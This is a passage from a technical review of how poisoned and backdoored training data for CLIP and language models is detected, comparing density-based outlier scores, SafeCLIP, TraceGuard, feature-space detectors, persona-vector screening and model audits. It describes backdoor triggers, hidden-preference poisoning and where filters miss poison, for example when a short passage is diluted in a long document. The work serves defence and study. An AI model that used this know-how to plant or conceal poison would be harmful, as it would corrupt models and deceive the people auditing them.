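| Slight warping | 83.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
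| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 36.2% | 78.3% | 86.2% |
| One targeted image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% | 98.5% |

On ResNet-50, the k-distance, SLOF and DAO all had an AUC above 96% for every attack. DAO's AUC was nearly identical to SLOF's there and within four points of it on ViT-B/16. The theory behind DAO didn't give it a consistent advantage. For the blended picture on ViT-B/16, DAO reached only 84.5%, while the plain k-distance reached 99.7%.

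Isolation forest, an outlier detector from 2008 that doesn't compare local densities, also did well on ResNet-50, with AUCs from 94.0% to almost 100%. The poison was so isolated on that model that most sensible outlier scores could detect it. Local comparison mattered more on ViT-B/16, where isolation forest's AUC fell to 54.7% for clean-label poison and 73.1% for the attack with several targets.

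The clean-label attack added the patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. The pictures match their captions, and both vary as much as they do in ordinary data, which probably leaves the poisoned images closer to clean data. The AUC of about 97% on ResNet-50 overstates how easy this poison was to detect, because catching 95% of it would mean flagging 11% to 13% of the clean pairs. For the ordinary patch trigger, it would mean flagging about 0.3%, but that is still roughly 6,000 clean pairs for some 220 poisoned ones. On ViT-B/16, catching 95% of the clean-label poison meant flagging around 80% of the clean data.

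Some attacks barely worked on ViT-B/16, which left less to detect. That can't be the only reason for the weaker results, because the warping attack succeeded only 12.2% of the time and the k-distance still detected it easily. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender use ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train whatever encoder they want. This is reasonable, but anyone who wants a transformer has to train an extra model first.

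The local methods scored the whole data set in about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples with unusually low model error, took 4.1 hours and was often close to chance. Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours because it searches each image for the smallest part that keeps the model's output the same. It performed very well on most ResNet-50 attacks but reached only 48.7% on clean-label poison.

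These times don't include training the CLIP model that the scores depend on. That took about 100 processor-hours, or roughly 25 hours on the same four processors. Retraining the model after removing the suspect pairs takes about as long.

### Retraining, and the comparison with SafeCLIP

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000 pairs, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. At most 1% of the removed pairs could have been poisoned.

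They compared the results with SafeCLIP, a robust training method. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, designed it to work in four steps:

1. Train the image and text encoders separately for five epochs (passes through the data). Similar images gather together and so do similar captions, but the model doesn't yet connect any image with its caption.
2. Train once on the pairs with a very low learning rate, to connect the two kinds of vector loosely.
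3. Measure the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and fit two bell curves to the results. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the curve with the higher average with a probability above 90%.
4. Continue normal CLIP training on the safe pairs only, and train on the other images and captions separately. After each epoch, recalculate the similarities and enlarge the safe set by one percentage point of the data.

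SafeCLIP has to separate the data before CLIP learns the poison. In one test by Yang and colleagues with a poison rate of 0.01%, image–caption similarity no longer distinguished poisoned pairs from clean ones after one epoch of normal training. Density scoring, by contrast, works only after its model has learned the trigger, because triggered images don't move away from the rest until then.

| Attack | No defence | 10% removed, normal retraining | 10% removed, retraining with extra objective | SafeCLIP on all data |
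|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 0.3% | 54.5% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| Faint blended picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 32.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| One targeted image | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
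| Accuracy on ordinary images | 16.2–17.1% | 15.8–16.7% | 17.4–17.9% | 16.7–17.6% |

All rows except the last give the attack success rate measured by Huang and colleagues. The extra objective trains the encoders to match each image or caption with its nearest neighbours. SafeCLIP uses a similar objective, so the column that includes the extra one is the fairer comparison.

Normal retraining reduced the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, but the photo-filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time and the attack with several targets 15.0%. The detector had ranked the poisoned pairs well in both cases. Removing 10% of the data should have left at most about 115 of the 2,300 poisoned pairs, judging by the false-positive rates at 95% recall. The patch attack succeeded every time with only 230 poisoned pairs, so about a hundred remaining pairs could plausibly have preserved part of a backdoor.

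Removing just 1% of the data stopped the patch attack, and removing 5% to 10% was effective against the others. None of these cuts reduced ordinary accuracy much, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the amount of junk in CC3M. However, the undefended models classified only about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, because 2.3 million pairs is little data for CLIP. When models are this weak, their average accuracy could easily fail to show that a filter had discarded good examples of rare subjects.

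SafeCLIP did far better in its own paper, where Yang and colleagues reported attack success rates on CC3M of 0% for targeted poisoning, patches, warping and clean-label poison, and 0.3% for blended pictures. Their poison rates were 0.05% to 0.15%, mostly higher than those in the table, so stronger attacks don't explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues used different trigger settings and trained for 30 epochs instead of 48. Huang's figure of 100% for targeted poisoning seems to come from a single image, whereas Yang's is an average over 16. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

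A defender can combine the two approaches by removing the most isolated pairs and then training on the rest with SafeCLIP or another robust method. The results in the column with the extra objective suggest that this works better than removal alone.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also scored their downloaded copy of CC3M without adding any poison, and looked at the top-ranked images by hand. Some were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available". The websites had removed the original pictures, but their captions were still in the dataset, so the captions didn't match the placeholders.

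Other images were nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These 798 images made up about 0.03% of the data set, three times the poison rate that was enough for the patch attack. Huang and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned the cake picture as a trigger.

To test this, they tried to recover the trigger from the trained model. Their program searched for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each part of the picture:

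$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m)\odot x.$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The program adjusted $m$ and $\Delta$ to bring the altered images close to the cake caption in feature space while keeping the mask small and the pattern smooth. The pattern it found looked like the birthday cake and had an attack success rate of 92.4% on ImageNet test images.

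The researchers then repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reimplements CLIP and publishes trained models. Other people had trained this model on the larger CC12M data set. The search again recovered a cake pattern, which had a success rate of 98.9%, so the backdoor already existed in a model that anyone could download.

This kind of search can find a pattern that fools a model even if the training data contained no trigger. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice on their own model with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns it found succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. This supports their interpretation, but the comparison wasn't quite equal because the search for the cake trigger began from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches began from random values. A fairer control would have started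 from a shark photograph.

There is no sign that anyone added the cakes to influence a model, so they are not poison in the usual sense, even though the effect is the same. The 798 near-copies form a dense cluster, so it is surprising that an outlier detector found them. Each one looked isolated because a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 of them on average. A search for near-duplicate images would probably have found them too.

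### Larger data sets and later tests

Huang and colleagues repeated the detection tests with ResNet-50 on two web-collected datasets, CC12M, which has about 12 million pairs, and RedCaps. On CC12M, the three density scores had AUCs above 99% for eight of nine attacks and 88% to 90% for clean-label poison. On RedCaps, clean-label poison was about as hard to detect as on CC12M, and the AUC for the plain patch at a 0.01% poisoning rate fell to about 94%. Training CLIP on CC12M took 400 processor-hours per attack, four times as many as on CC3M, and LAION-5B is about 400 times the size of CC12M.

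There has been little independent confirmation since. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DAO with their own detector, CASCADE, on CC3M and reported average AUCs of 92.9% for DAO and 98.7% for CASCADE across nine attacks. But four of the nine DAO figures exactly match Huang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results, although Chen and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 encoder and a poison rate five times as high. Those four are unlikely to be new measurements. If they come from the ViT-B/16 tests, the comparison understates DAO's performance on ResNet-50, where it scored over 99% for the same kinds of trigger. For four attacks that Huang and colleagues had not tried, the DAO figures range from 94.2% to 97.1%.

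CASCADE doesn't need a model trained on the suspect data. It uses part of an image-captioning program to predict a caption vector from each image, then measures how much better the predicted caption fits it than the caption the image came with. CASCADE treats the 100 pairs with the largest difference as examples of poison and flags other pairs with similar captions. This adds about 12 minutes to training. The method depends on poisoned captions resembling one another, as they did in the main tests, where the attacker inserted one target word into a set of templates.

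*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for a method it calls Detect-CLIP, which appears to be that of Huang and colleagues. Averaged over 19 attacks, the method found 7.4% of the poison and flagged 3.8% of the clean data. Against a patch backdoor, it flagged 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking pairs at random. The AUC for a similar attack had been over 99% on ResNet-50. Such a large gap suggests a different set-up rather than a harder attack. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the defender filters the data with public encoders before any training. If they ran the method this way, the encoder had never learned the trigger, so the method had little chance of working.

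The same tests included the ordinary CLIP similarity filter. Using an encoder that had not trained on the poison, it found 97.4% of the patch-backdoor poison and all the targeted poison while discarding under 5% of the clean pairs. A trusted CLIP model may therefore be enough when the captions are plainly wrong, and density scoring adds less in those cases than one would expect from its AUCs. But the filter found none of the poison in two attacks on models that answer questions about images, where the text was plausible for the picture.

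TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own method, looks for more subtle inconsistencies between pairs. One of its six measurements takes the 10 images most similar to a given image and averages the similarity between its caption and theirs:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \langle e(y_i), e(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $N_k(i)$ contains the $k=10$ nearest images, $e(y_i)$ is the vector of caption $i$, scaled to length 1, and the brackets denote the cosine similarity. A picture of a dog with a caption about bananas scores low, because the captions of similar pictures mention dogs. Other measurements record how often a phrase recurs in the data, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by each measurement, looks for pairs that are near the top of several rankings, and chooses from the data how many to remove.

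TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After retraining, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But in one text-based attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 20% of the data in data sets that contained no poison.

TraceGuard's most serious weakness for web data is that it can miss poison at low rates. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for one attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tested between zero and 5%. Its measurements depend on a pattern that recurs often enough to stand out in the whole data set. Density scoring in random batches worked at rates hundreds of times lower, but only with a CLIP model that had already learned the poison.

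## Does feature-space scoring work on language-model training text?

Feature-space detectors have done badly in several tests on language-model text. They flagged much of the clean data, missed most of the poison, or left the attack working. But one of the most recent tests gave the detectors no clean data to compare the poison with, so its result is weaker evidence against them.

Text for training a language model has no class labels. Chen and colleagues separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones without error, but every review had a rating, and their detector searched one rating at a time. A defender who wants to divide web pages into smaller, more uniform groups has to create those groups, for example by topic, language or source site.

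Without such groups, the harmless variation is very large. A corpus contains recipes, court judgments and computer programs, and the biggest differences between their vectors are unrelated to poisoning. Spectral Signatures finds the direction of greatest variation, which in a mixed corpus is more likely to separate English from Spanish than poisoned pages from clean ones.

### Choosing a vector for a document

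An image classifier usually produces one vector per image in each layer. A language model produces one per token in each layer, so the defender has to decide how to combine the token vectors into one for the whole document. The defender also has to decide which model to use.

The option that takes the least compute is a general sentence embedder, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It needs no training on the suspect data, but this also means the poison can't affect how it represents text. Its vectors represent what a text is about, which a rare trigger phrase or a slight slant in the wording may hardly change.

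The defender can instead use the activations of a model trained on the suspect text. If that model has learned a backdoor, the trigger can affect the vectors of later tokens as well as its own, because the model computes each token's vector partly from earlier tokens and now predicts different text after the trigger. However, the defender has to train the model before screening anything. A smaller model would take less compute to train but might not learn the same backdoor. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that one type of backdoor was much weaker in a small model than in a larger one.

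It is also possible to measure how training changes a document's vector:

$$d(x) = r_{\text{after}}(x) - r_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ come from the same layer of the model before and after it trains on the suspect data. Both vectors describe the same document, so much of what they record about its topic should cancel out. Training on clean data changes the activations too, so a large difference is not in itself a sign of poison.

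### How a long document hides a short passage

The simplest way to get one vector for a document is to average its token vectors. Suppose a document has $L$ tokens, $s$ of them poisoned. If $c$ is the average vector of the clean tokens and $p$ that of the poisoned ones, the document's vector is

$$\bar r = \Big(1-\frac{s}{L}\Big)c + \frac{s}{L}\,p = c + \frac{s}{L}\,(p-c).$$

The poison therefore shifts the document's average by only $s/L$ of the distance between $c$ and $p$. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into saved web pages averaged about 50 tokens. In a 2,000-token document, such a comment makes up 2.5% of the average.

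Even if the poisoned tokens lie ten standard deviations out in some direction, measured by the spread between ordinary documents, the comment moves its document by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the vectors are roughly Gaussian, a threshold of three standard deviations flags 0.30% of the documents with a comment and 0.13% of the clean ones, so the detector misses almost all the poisoned documents.

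Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents would be easier to find because nearly a quarter of a typical one was poison. Under the same assumptions, a typical document would move by 2.4 standard deviations, and the threshold would flag about 27% of these documents.

Splitting documents into shorter pieces reduces the dilution. If the defender cuts the 2,000 tokens into 20 pieces and the comment falls within one of them, it makes up half of that piece. Short pieces vary more than whole documents because each contains less text. If their standard deviation is twice as large, the piece with the comment lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the same threshold catches it 31% of the time. But each clean document now has 20 chances of a false alarm, so if the pieces vary independently, 2.7% of clean documents contain at least one flagged piece, about twenty times as many as before.

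These figures depend on the assumed distance, and a real model's token vectors also influence one another. Other ways of combining tokens might work better than averaging. For example, a detector could give unusual tokens more weight, but this would also give more weight to names, typos and foreign words.

### An early test on program code

One of the first tests on language-model data used source code from public repositories. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned programs that suggest how to complete a line of code. The poisoned training files encouraged insecure suggestions, such as an outdated encryption mode or connection protocol. Some attacks affected all users, while others targeted the code of one project or developer.

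Schuster and colleagues attacked two models. Pythia was a recurrent network that read code as a tree of grammatical elements. The other model used GPT-2, a transformer with over 100 million parameters that read code as ordinary text. The researchers then applied Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to the last hidden state that the poisoned model computed for each sequence of tokens.

The test favoured the defender, who could use files from the attacker's own poisoning set. The results were still poor.

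| Model and attack | Activation Clustering: poison found | Clean files flagged | Spectral Signatures: poison found | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all users, encryption | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, all users, protocol | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2, targeted, encryption | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, targeted, protocol | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
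| Pythia, all users, encryption | 100% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia, all users, protocol | 100% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia, targeted, encryption | 100% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, targeted, protocol | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100% | 17.8% |

Spectral Signatures flagged clean files at a higher rate than poisoned ones in six of the eight tests. In the first row, its true-positive rate was 80% and its false-positive rate was 83.2%, so removing files at random would have worked slightly better.

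Activation Clustering always did better than chance, and on Pythia it found nearly all the poison. But it also flagged at least a third of the clean files every time. One would expect false-positive rates near 50% if k-means were mostly dividing the clean files by some harmless feature.

The best result in the table is 100% detection of targeted protocol poison on Pythia. Even with that result, a corpus of 100,000 clean and 800 poisoned files would produce 17,800 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

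Weak attacks don't explain the failures on GPT-2. In the attacks on all users, the insecure choice became the model's top suggestion in at least 90% of tests of the encryption mode and the protocol. Dilution may be part of the explanation, since most of the added lines were ordinary code. The attacks added at least 800 files with about 180,000 lines in total, or roughly 200 per file. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether shorter sections would have been easier to detect.

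If a defender knows which suggestion the attacker wants to promote, a text search may be more useful than either detector. Schuster and colleagues mention looking for files with many references to a known trigger or insecure setting. This doesn't help when the target is unknown, and many legitimate programs contain the same insecure settings.

### Filtering crowdsourced fine-tuning data

More recently, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested fine-tuning data that users contribute. It added 100 poisoned records, just under 2% of the total, to 5,040 benign ones, mostly about mathematics and programming. The poison made the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other users had contributed.

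Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), a text anomaly detector from 2019, performed best among the several existing filters and anomaly detectors tested. CVDD starts from word embeddings and learns a few typical contexts. A text far from these contexts gets a high anomaly score. CVDD gives some words more weight than others, so unlike a plain average, it can in principle concentrate on a few important words.

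CVDD reached an F1 score of 0.378. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{n + m},$$

where $TP$ is the number of poisoned records found, $n$ the number of records flagged and $m$ the number of poisoned records in the data. A perfect detector scores 1. With 100 poisoned records among 5,140, flagging everything would score 0.04, so CVDD clearly picked up some signal.

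CVDD's F1 of 0.378 doesn't determine how many poisoned records it found, but it narrows the range. If every flagged record had been poisoned, CVDD would have found 23 or 24 of them. According to Furukawa and Oprea, most of the poison remained undetected, so CVDD found fewer than 50. A detector that found 45 poisoned records with the same F1 would have flagged about 138 records, 93 of them benign.

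That leaves more than 50 of the 100 poisoned records in the data, which is probably enough for the attack to work. In separate experiments with only 50 poisoned records, the share of training questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% for another. The detector might catch the most effective records, though, and the rest would then do less damage than in those experiments.

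A false-positive rate in this range would be tolerable for a fine-tuning set. In the example with 45 hits, the defender loses fewer than 2% of the benign records. The problem here is missed poison, whereas in the code-completion test it was mostly false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more poison but also raise more false alarms, and the F1 score doesn't show how many more.

### A test with nothing but poison

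Draganov and colleagues tested four feature-space detectors on their fine-tuning sets, in which the answers carried a hidden preference without mentioning its target. They filtered each set, trained GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained, and asked the model roughly 50 questions, such as which religion it preferred. The table shows how often it named the target.

| Target | No filter | Random removal of 10% | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the same poison |
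|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

None of the four detectors clearly stopped the attack. Attack success after filtering ranged from 30% to 82%, compared with almost zero for models trained on clean answers. With only about 50 questions per model, differences of ten percentage points can easily arise by chance. For all four targets, attack success was lower with Activation Clustering than with random removal or no filter, but this may be because Activation Clustering removed more data.

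But the test's design made this result almost inevitable. The data sets contained only poisoned answers by default, and the paper mentions no exception for these detectors. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE look for a poisoned minority that differs from the clean majority. Here there was no clean majority, so any examples left after filtering would still be poisoned.

This matters especially for this attack because its success depends on the poisoned share of the data. If a detector found half the poison in a set that was 40% poisoned and removed no clean answers, the share would fall to 25% and the attack should weaken. The same detector would leave the share at 100% in a set with no clean answers. The test shows that these filters can't fix a fully poisoned set, but it gives little evidence of how well they would separate poisoned answers from clean ones.

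The vectors also put the detectors at a disadvantage. They came from running each prompt and its answer together through all-MPNet-v2, a general sentence embedder that had not trained on the poison. Many answers were only a few words long, such as a temperature converted to Fahrenheit, so the prompt probably determined most of the vector. The paper's implementation details for its defences omit the settings for the four detectors, such as the assumed poison rate or the number of answers removed.

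The last column of the table is better evidence that the poison is hard to detect. It shows results for a classifier, based on a four-billion-parameter model, that Draganov and colleagues trained to sort single examples into clean data and the four kinds of poison. They used 12,000 examples of each of the five classes, including those held back for testing. Even with labelled examples of exactly the right poison to learn from, the classifier was right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

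The signal was strongest for Stalin, where the classifier's F1 score was 0.60 and filtering reduced attack success to zero. For Catholicism, the F1 score was 0.26 and the attack still succeeded 34% of the time. The United Kingdom attack still succeeded 36% of the time, even though filtering left only 4,266 training examples, fewer than for any other target. Having less training data therefore can't fully explain why filtering stopped the Stalin attack.

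A signal this weak in single answers could still be clear in the average of many. If poison moves each answer by a tenth of a standard deviation, one answer is almost no evidence, but the average of 10,000 answers lies ten standard errors from the clean average. A defender would need a batch of answers from the same contributor and a comparable clean batch. The test would apply to the batch as a whole and would not identify particular poisoned answers.

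Filters applied to the text itself were no more successful. Draganov and colleagues tried a word-frequency filter and an LLM judge, a language model that classifies each example as one to keep or remove. They gave the "informed" version of the judge a description of how the attack worked and the target the attack favoured. The informed word-frequency filter compared the data with clean answers produced in the same way as the poisoned ones.

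| Training data | Word filter: poison found | Clean data flagged | LLM judge: poison found | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an unusual trigger word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to imitate Hitler, informed filters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes, informed filters | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden preferences | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
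| Hidden preferences, informed filters | 4.3–5.4% | not given | 1.4–5.8% | not given |

The uninformed judge flagged a larger share of the clean answers than of those with a hidden preference. But the same kinds of filter easily caught the trigger word, so a defender doesn't need feature-space scoring for every attack on text. Counting words or asking a language model may be enough when the poison contains a conspicuous string or theme. A feature-space detector would help most where these simpler filters fail, but the evidence for it is weakest in those cases.

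Paraphrasing every answer was a better defense than any of the text filters, but still a weak one. Averaged over four models and four targets, attack success was 56% after random removal, 48% after filtering by the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing.

### Looking for a known trait in the activations

When a defender already has a particular harm in mind, such as flattery or political bias, the model's activations can provide a more specific score than distance from normal data. The defender has the model answer the same prompts with and without the trait and averages the difference:

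$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^{\text{trait}} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\big).$$

Here $a_i^{\text{trait}}$ and $a_i^{\text{plain}}$ are activations from the same layer for the two answers to prompt $i$. Each training example $x$ gets the score $a(x)\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$, the position of its activations along the direction $v$. In 2025, Anthropic proposed screening training data with such directions, which it called persona vectors.

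The method needs no class labels, and differences in topic matter less because the score depends only on the component along $v$. But someone has to choose the trait beforehand. A direction for flattery is unlikely to reveal a preference for one country, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to try many directions.

An experiment by Draganov and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They used 500 prompts to compute directions of this kind for targets such as Catholicism and Stalin, in the middle layer of a small Gemma model. They then added the direction to the model's activations while it wrote 10,000 answers, rather than using it to score data. Many of these answers openly expressed the sentiment, for example by bringing God into an explanation of why animal habitats matter.

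Models trained on the openly slanted answers picked up little of the preference. They named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time in most settings, and never more than 26%. The same two models had done so 86% and 92% of the time after training on the filtered Catholicism answers, which never mentioned Catholicism, though that training set was larger.

An example that expresses a trait strongly can thus teach it less well than one that doesn't express it openly. A score based on the direction would presumably rank the openly slanted answers highest, although they were the less effective poison. Draganov and colleagues did not compute this score for their filtered answers, so it might have picked up something that human readers and LLM judges missed. They also note that other ways of steering a model might transfer the preference better.

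They recommend more work on model internals. Promising approaches, in their view, include comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, and the method of *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026), which uses interpretability tools to describe the concepts that preference data encourages. A defender who doesn't know which trait to look for could read such a description to see what the data is likely to teach and decide whether any of it is unwanted.

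### Examining the trained model instead of the data

Some defenders train the model first and then compare its behaviour with the original's. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for poison that makes a model insert content chosen by the attacker whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing verse. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger word.

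Their method needs only the outputs of the two models and has two stages. It begins with a list of 141 tasks, each represented by up to 30 prompts. The original model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then process the same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac12(p_i+q_i),$$

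where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the fine-tuned and original models. If there are two possible tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 50% and 50% while the other gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.005. If one model gives 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%, it is 0.37. The auditor averages the divergence over all positions and prompts for a task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

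Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a high average is only a reason to look more closely. In the second stage, the auditor samples answers from both models and searches for phrases of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. The method reports poisoning if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers to one of the three tasks. It ignores phrases that only repeat words from the prompt.

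Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each had trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 1.0% to 4.8%. They report that the method works across a range of attacks and raises few false alarms on clean models. It was more likely to detect more successful attacks, which is useful because missed attacks tend to be weak. However, a phrase that appears in 40% of answers could still do harm and would fall below the threshold.

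In the same study, differences in the models' hidden states and attention activations did no better than output probabilities at identifying which task the attacker had chosen to poison. This is discouraging for scoring by changes in activations, but it doesn't show how well those changes would separate poisoned training examples from clean ones.

The method doesn't score training data, so it can't replace a detector that does. It could still help a defender find the poison, because they can search the training set for a suspicious phrase. This works if the poisoned examples contain the phrase, as they did in two of the three kinds of attack that Sun and colleagues tested. In the third, different examples contained different members of a category, such as animals. The method also depends on the auditor's list of tasks including the one the attacker chose.

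Hidden preferences are harder to audit. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a preference for Reagan, a judge model flagged a problem in every run, compared with 30% of runs on a clean model. But it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of the runs on any model. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, the judge flagged a problem in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the model, and never identified it as a backdoor.

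All these audits, like the 2026 filtering tests, concern fine-tuning on roughly 1,000 to 50,000 examples, so they don't show how well a detector would work on the web text used for pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes a model can compare it with the original. That comparison is harder for pretraining, which starts from random values, because nearly everything the model does afterwards is new.

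## Can poisoned data be indistinguishable from clean data?

Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of a hidden preference misjudged most individual answers. Such failures may mean that the detectors need improvement, or that the data contains too little information to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can recognise backdoor poison in general without assumptions about the data or the attack.

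### Triggers as ordinary features

Their first premise is that a trigger is a feature like any other. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that gives 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for the rest, so "contains cat ears" and "contains a small red square" are both features. A network learns to rely on either one if it helps predict the labels, regardless of how the feature got into the images.

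The second premise is that natural data already contain features that work like triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data label the photograph "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures of other things makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer". The birthday-cake pictures in CC3M are a similar case, and as far as anyone knows, nobody planted any of these features.

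The tennis ball is an imperfect example because the altered photograph does contain one, so the answer is partly right. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment, where they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat", even though a hat is no evidence of a cat.

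Poisoned data can be identical to clean data. For example, a data set might contain pictures of cats in hats, either because an attacker pasted in the hats or because cat owners like to photograph their pets in them. A detector that sees only the data gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A better network can't fix this, because the defender needs outside information, either about what natural pictures look like or about what an attacker is likely to do.

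Methods from robust statistics assume this information. SPECTRE, for example, assumes that clean representations are roughly bell-shaped. But nobody has a comparable description of how natural photographs are distributed.

The hat experiment shows that a natural object can serve as a trigger, but it does not show that existing detectors would miss it, which the argument requires. Khaddaj and colleagues report no test of a detector on the pictures. They also concede that the pictures are only somewhat realistic and that more careful editing might be necessary to fool a person.

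### What defences assume

If every detector needs assumptions, a defender should know which ones it makes and how they can fail. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds.

| Assumption | Example of a defence | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separability: poisoned and clean samples lie apart in feature space | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SPECTRE | Attackers who know that a detector relies on separability have reduced it |
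| Structure of the trigger: it is small or has a certain shape | Neural Cleanse | A trigger that is large but inconspicuous, such as a hat |
| Effect on accuracy: poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Clean-label poison, which can help because its labels are correct |
| Structure of the clean data: common features are enough for good accuracy | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Many useful features are rare |

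The last assumption allows a guarantee against any trigger. Suppose a developer divides 50,000 images among 250 models and classifies each input by a vote of the models. Each poisoned image can corrupt only one model. If the vote on some input is 140 to 100, each corrupted model can narrow the gap by at most two votes, so fewer than 20 poisoned images can't change the result. But each model has trained on only 200 images, so it has seen few examples of any rare feature and is less accurate. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, such methods can guarantee protection only against small amounts of poison if they are to remain competitive in accuracy.

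### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To make this precise, they define the support of a feature, $\Phi(S)$, as the set of samples in the training set $S$ that have it. The support of a trigger includes all the poisoned samples.

The strength of a feature is the effect of one more training sample that has it. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on samples with the feature when the model has trained on exactly $k$ others with it. The margin is the network's score for the sample's label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is then

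$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose the average margin on images with a red square is −4 when the training data contains none of them and 6 when it contains 100. The average strength over that range is then 10/100, or 0.1 per image. The feature "contains sky" would have a strength close to zero, because one more picture of the sky hardly changes the model.

Khaddaj and colleagues formally assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support. They reason that an attacker needs the trigger to raise the margin from low to high, so its strength must be large at some point in between. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one.

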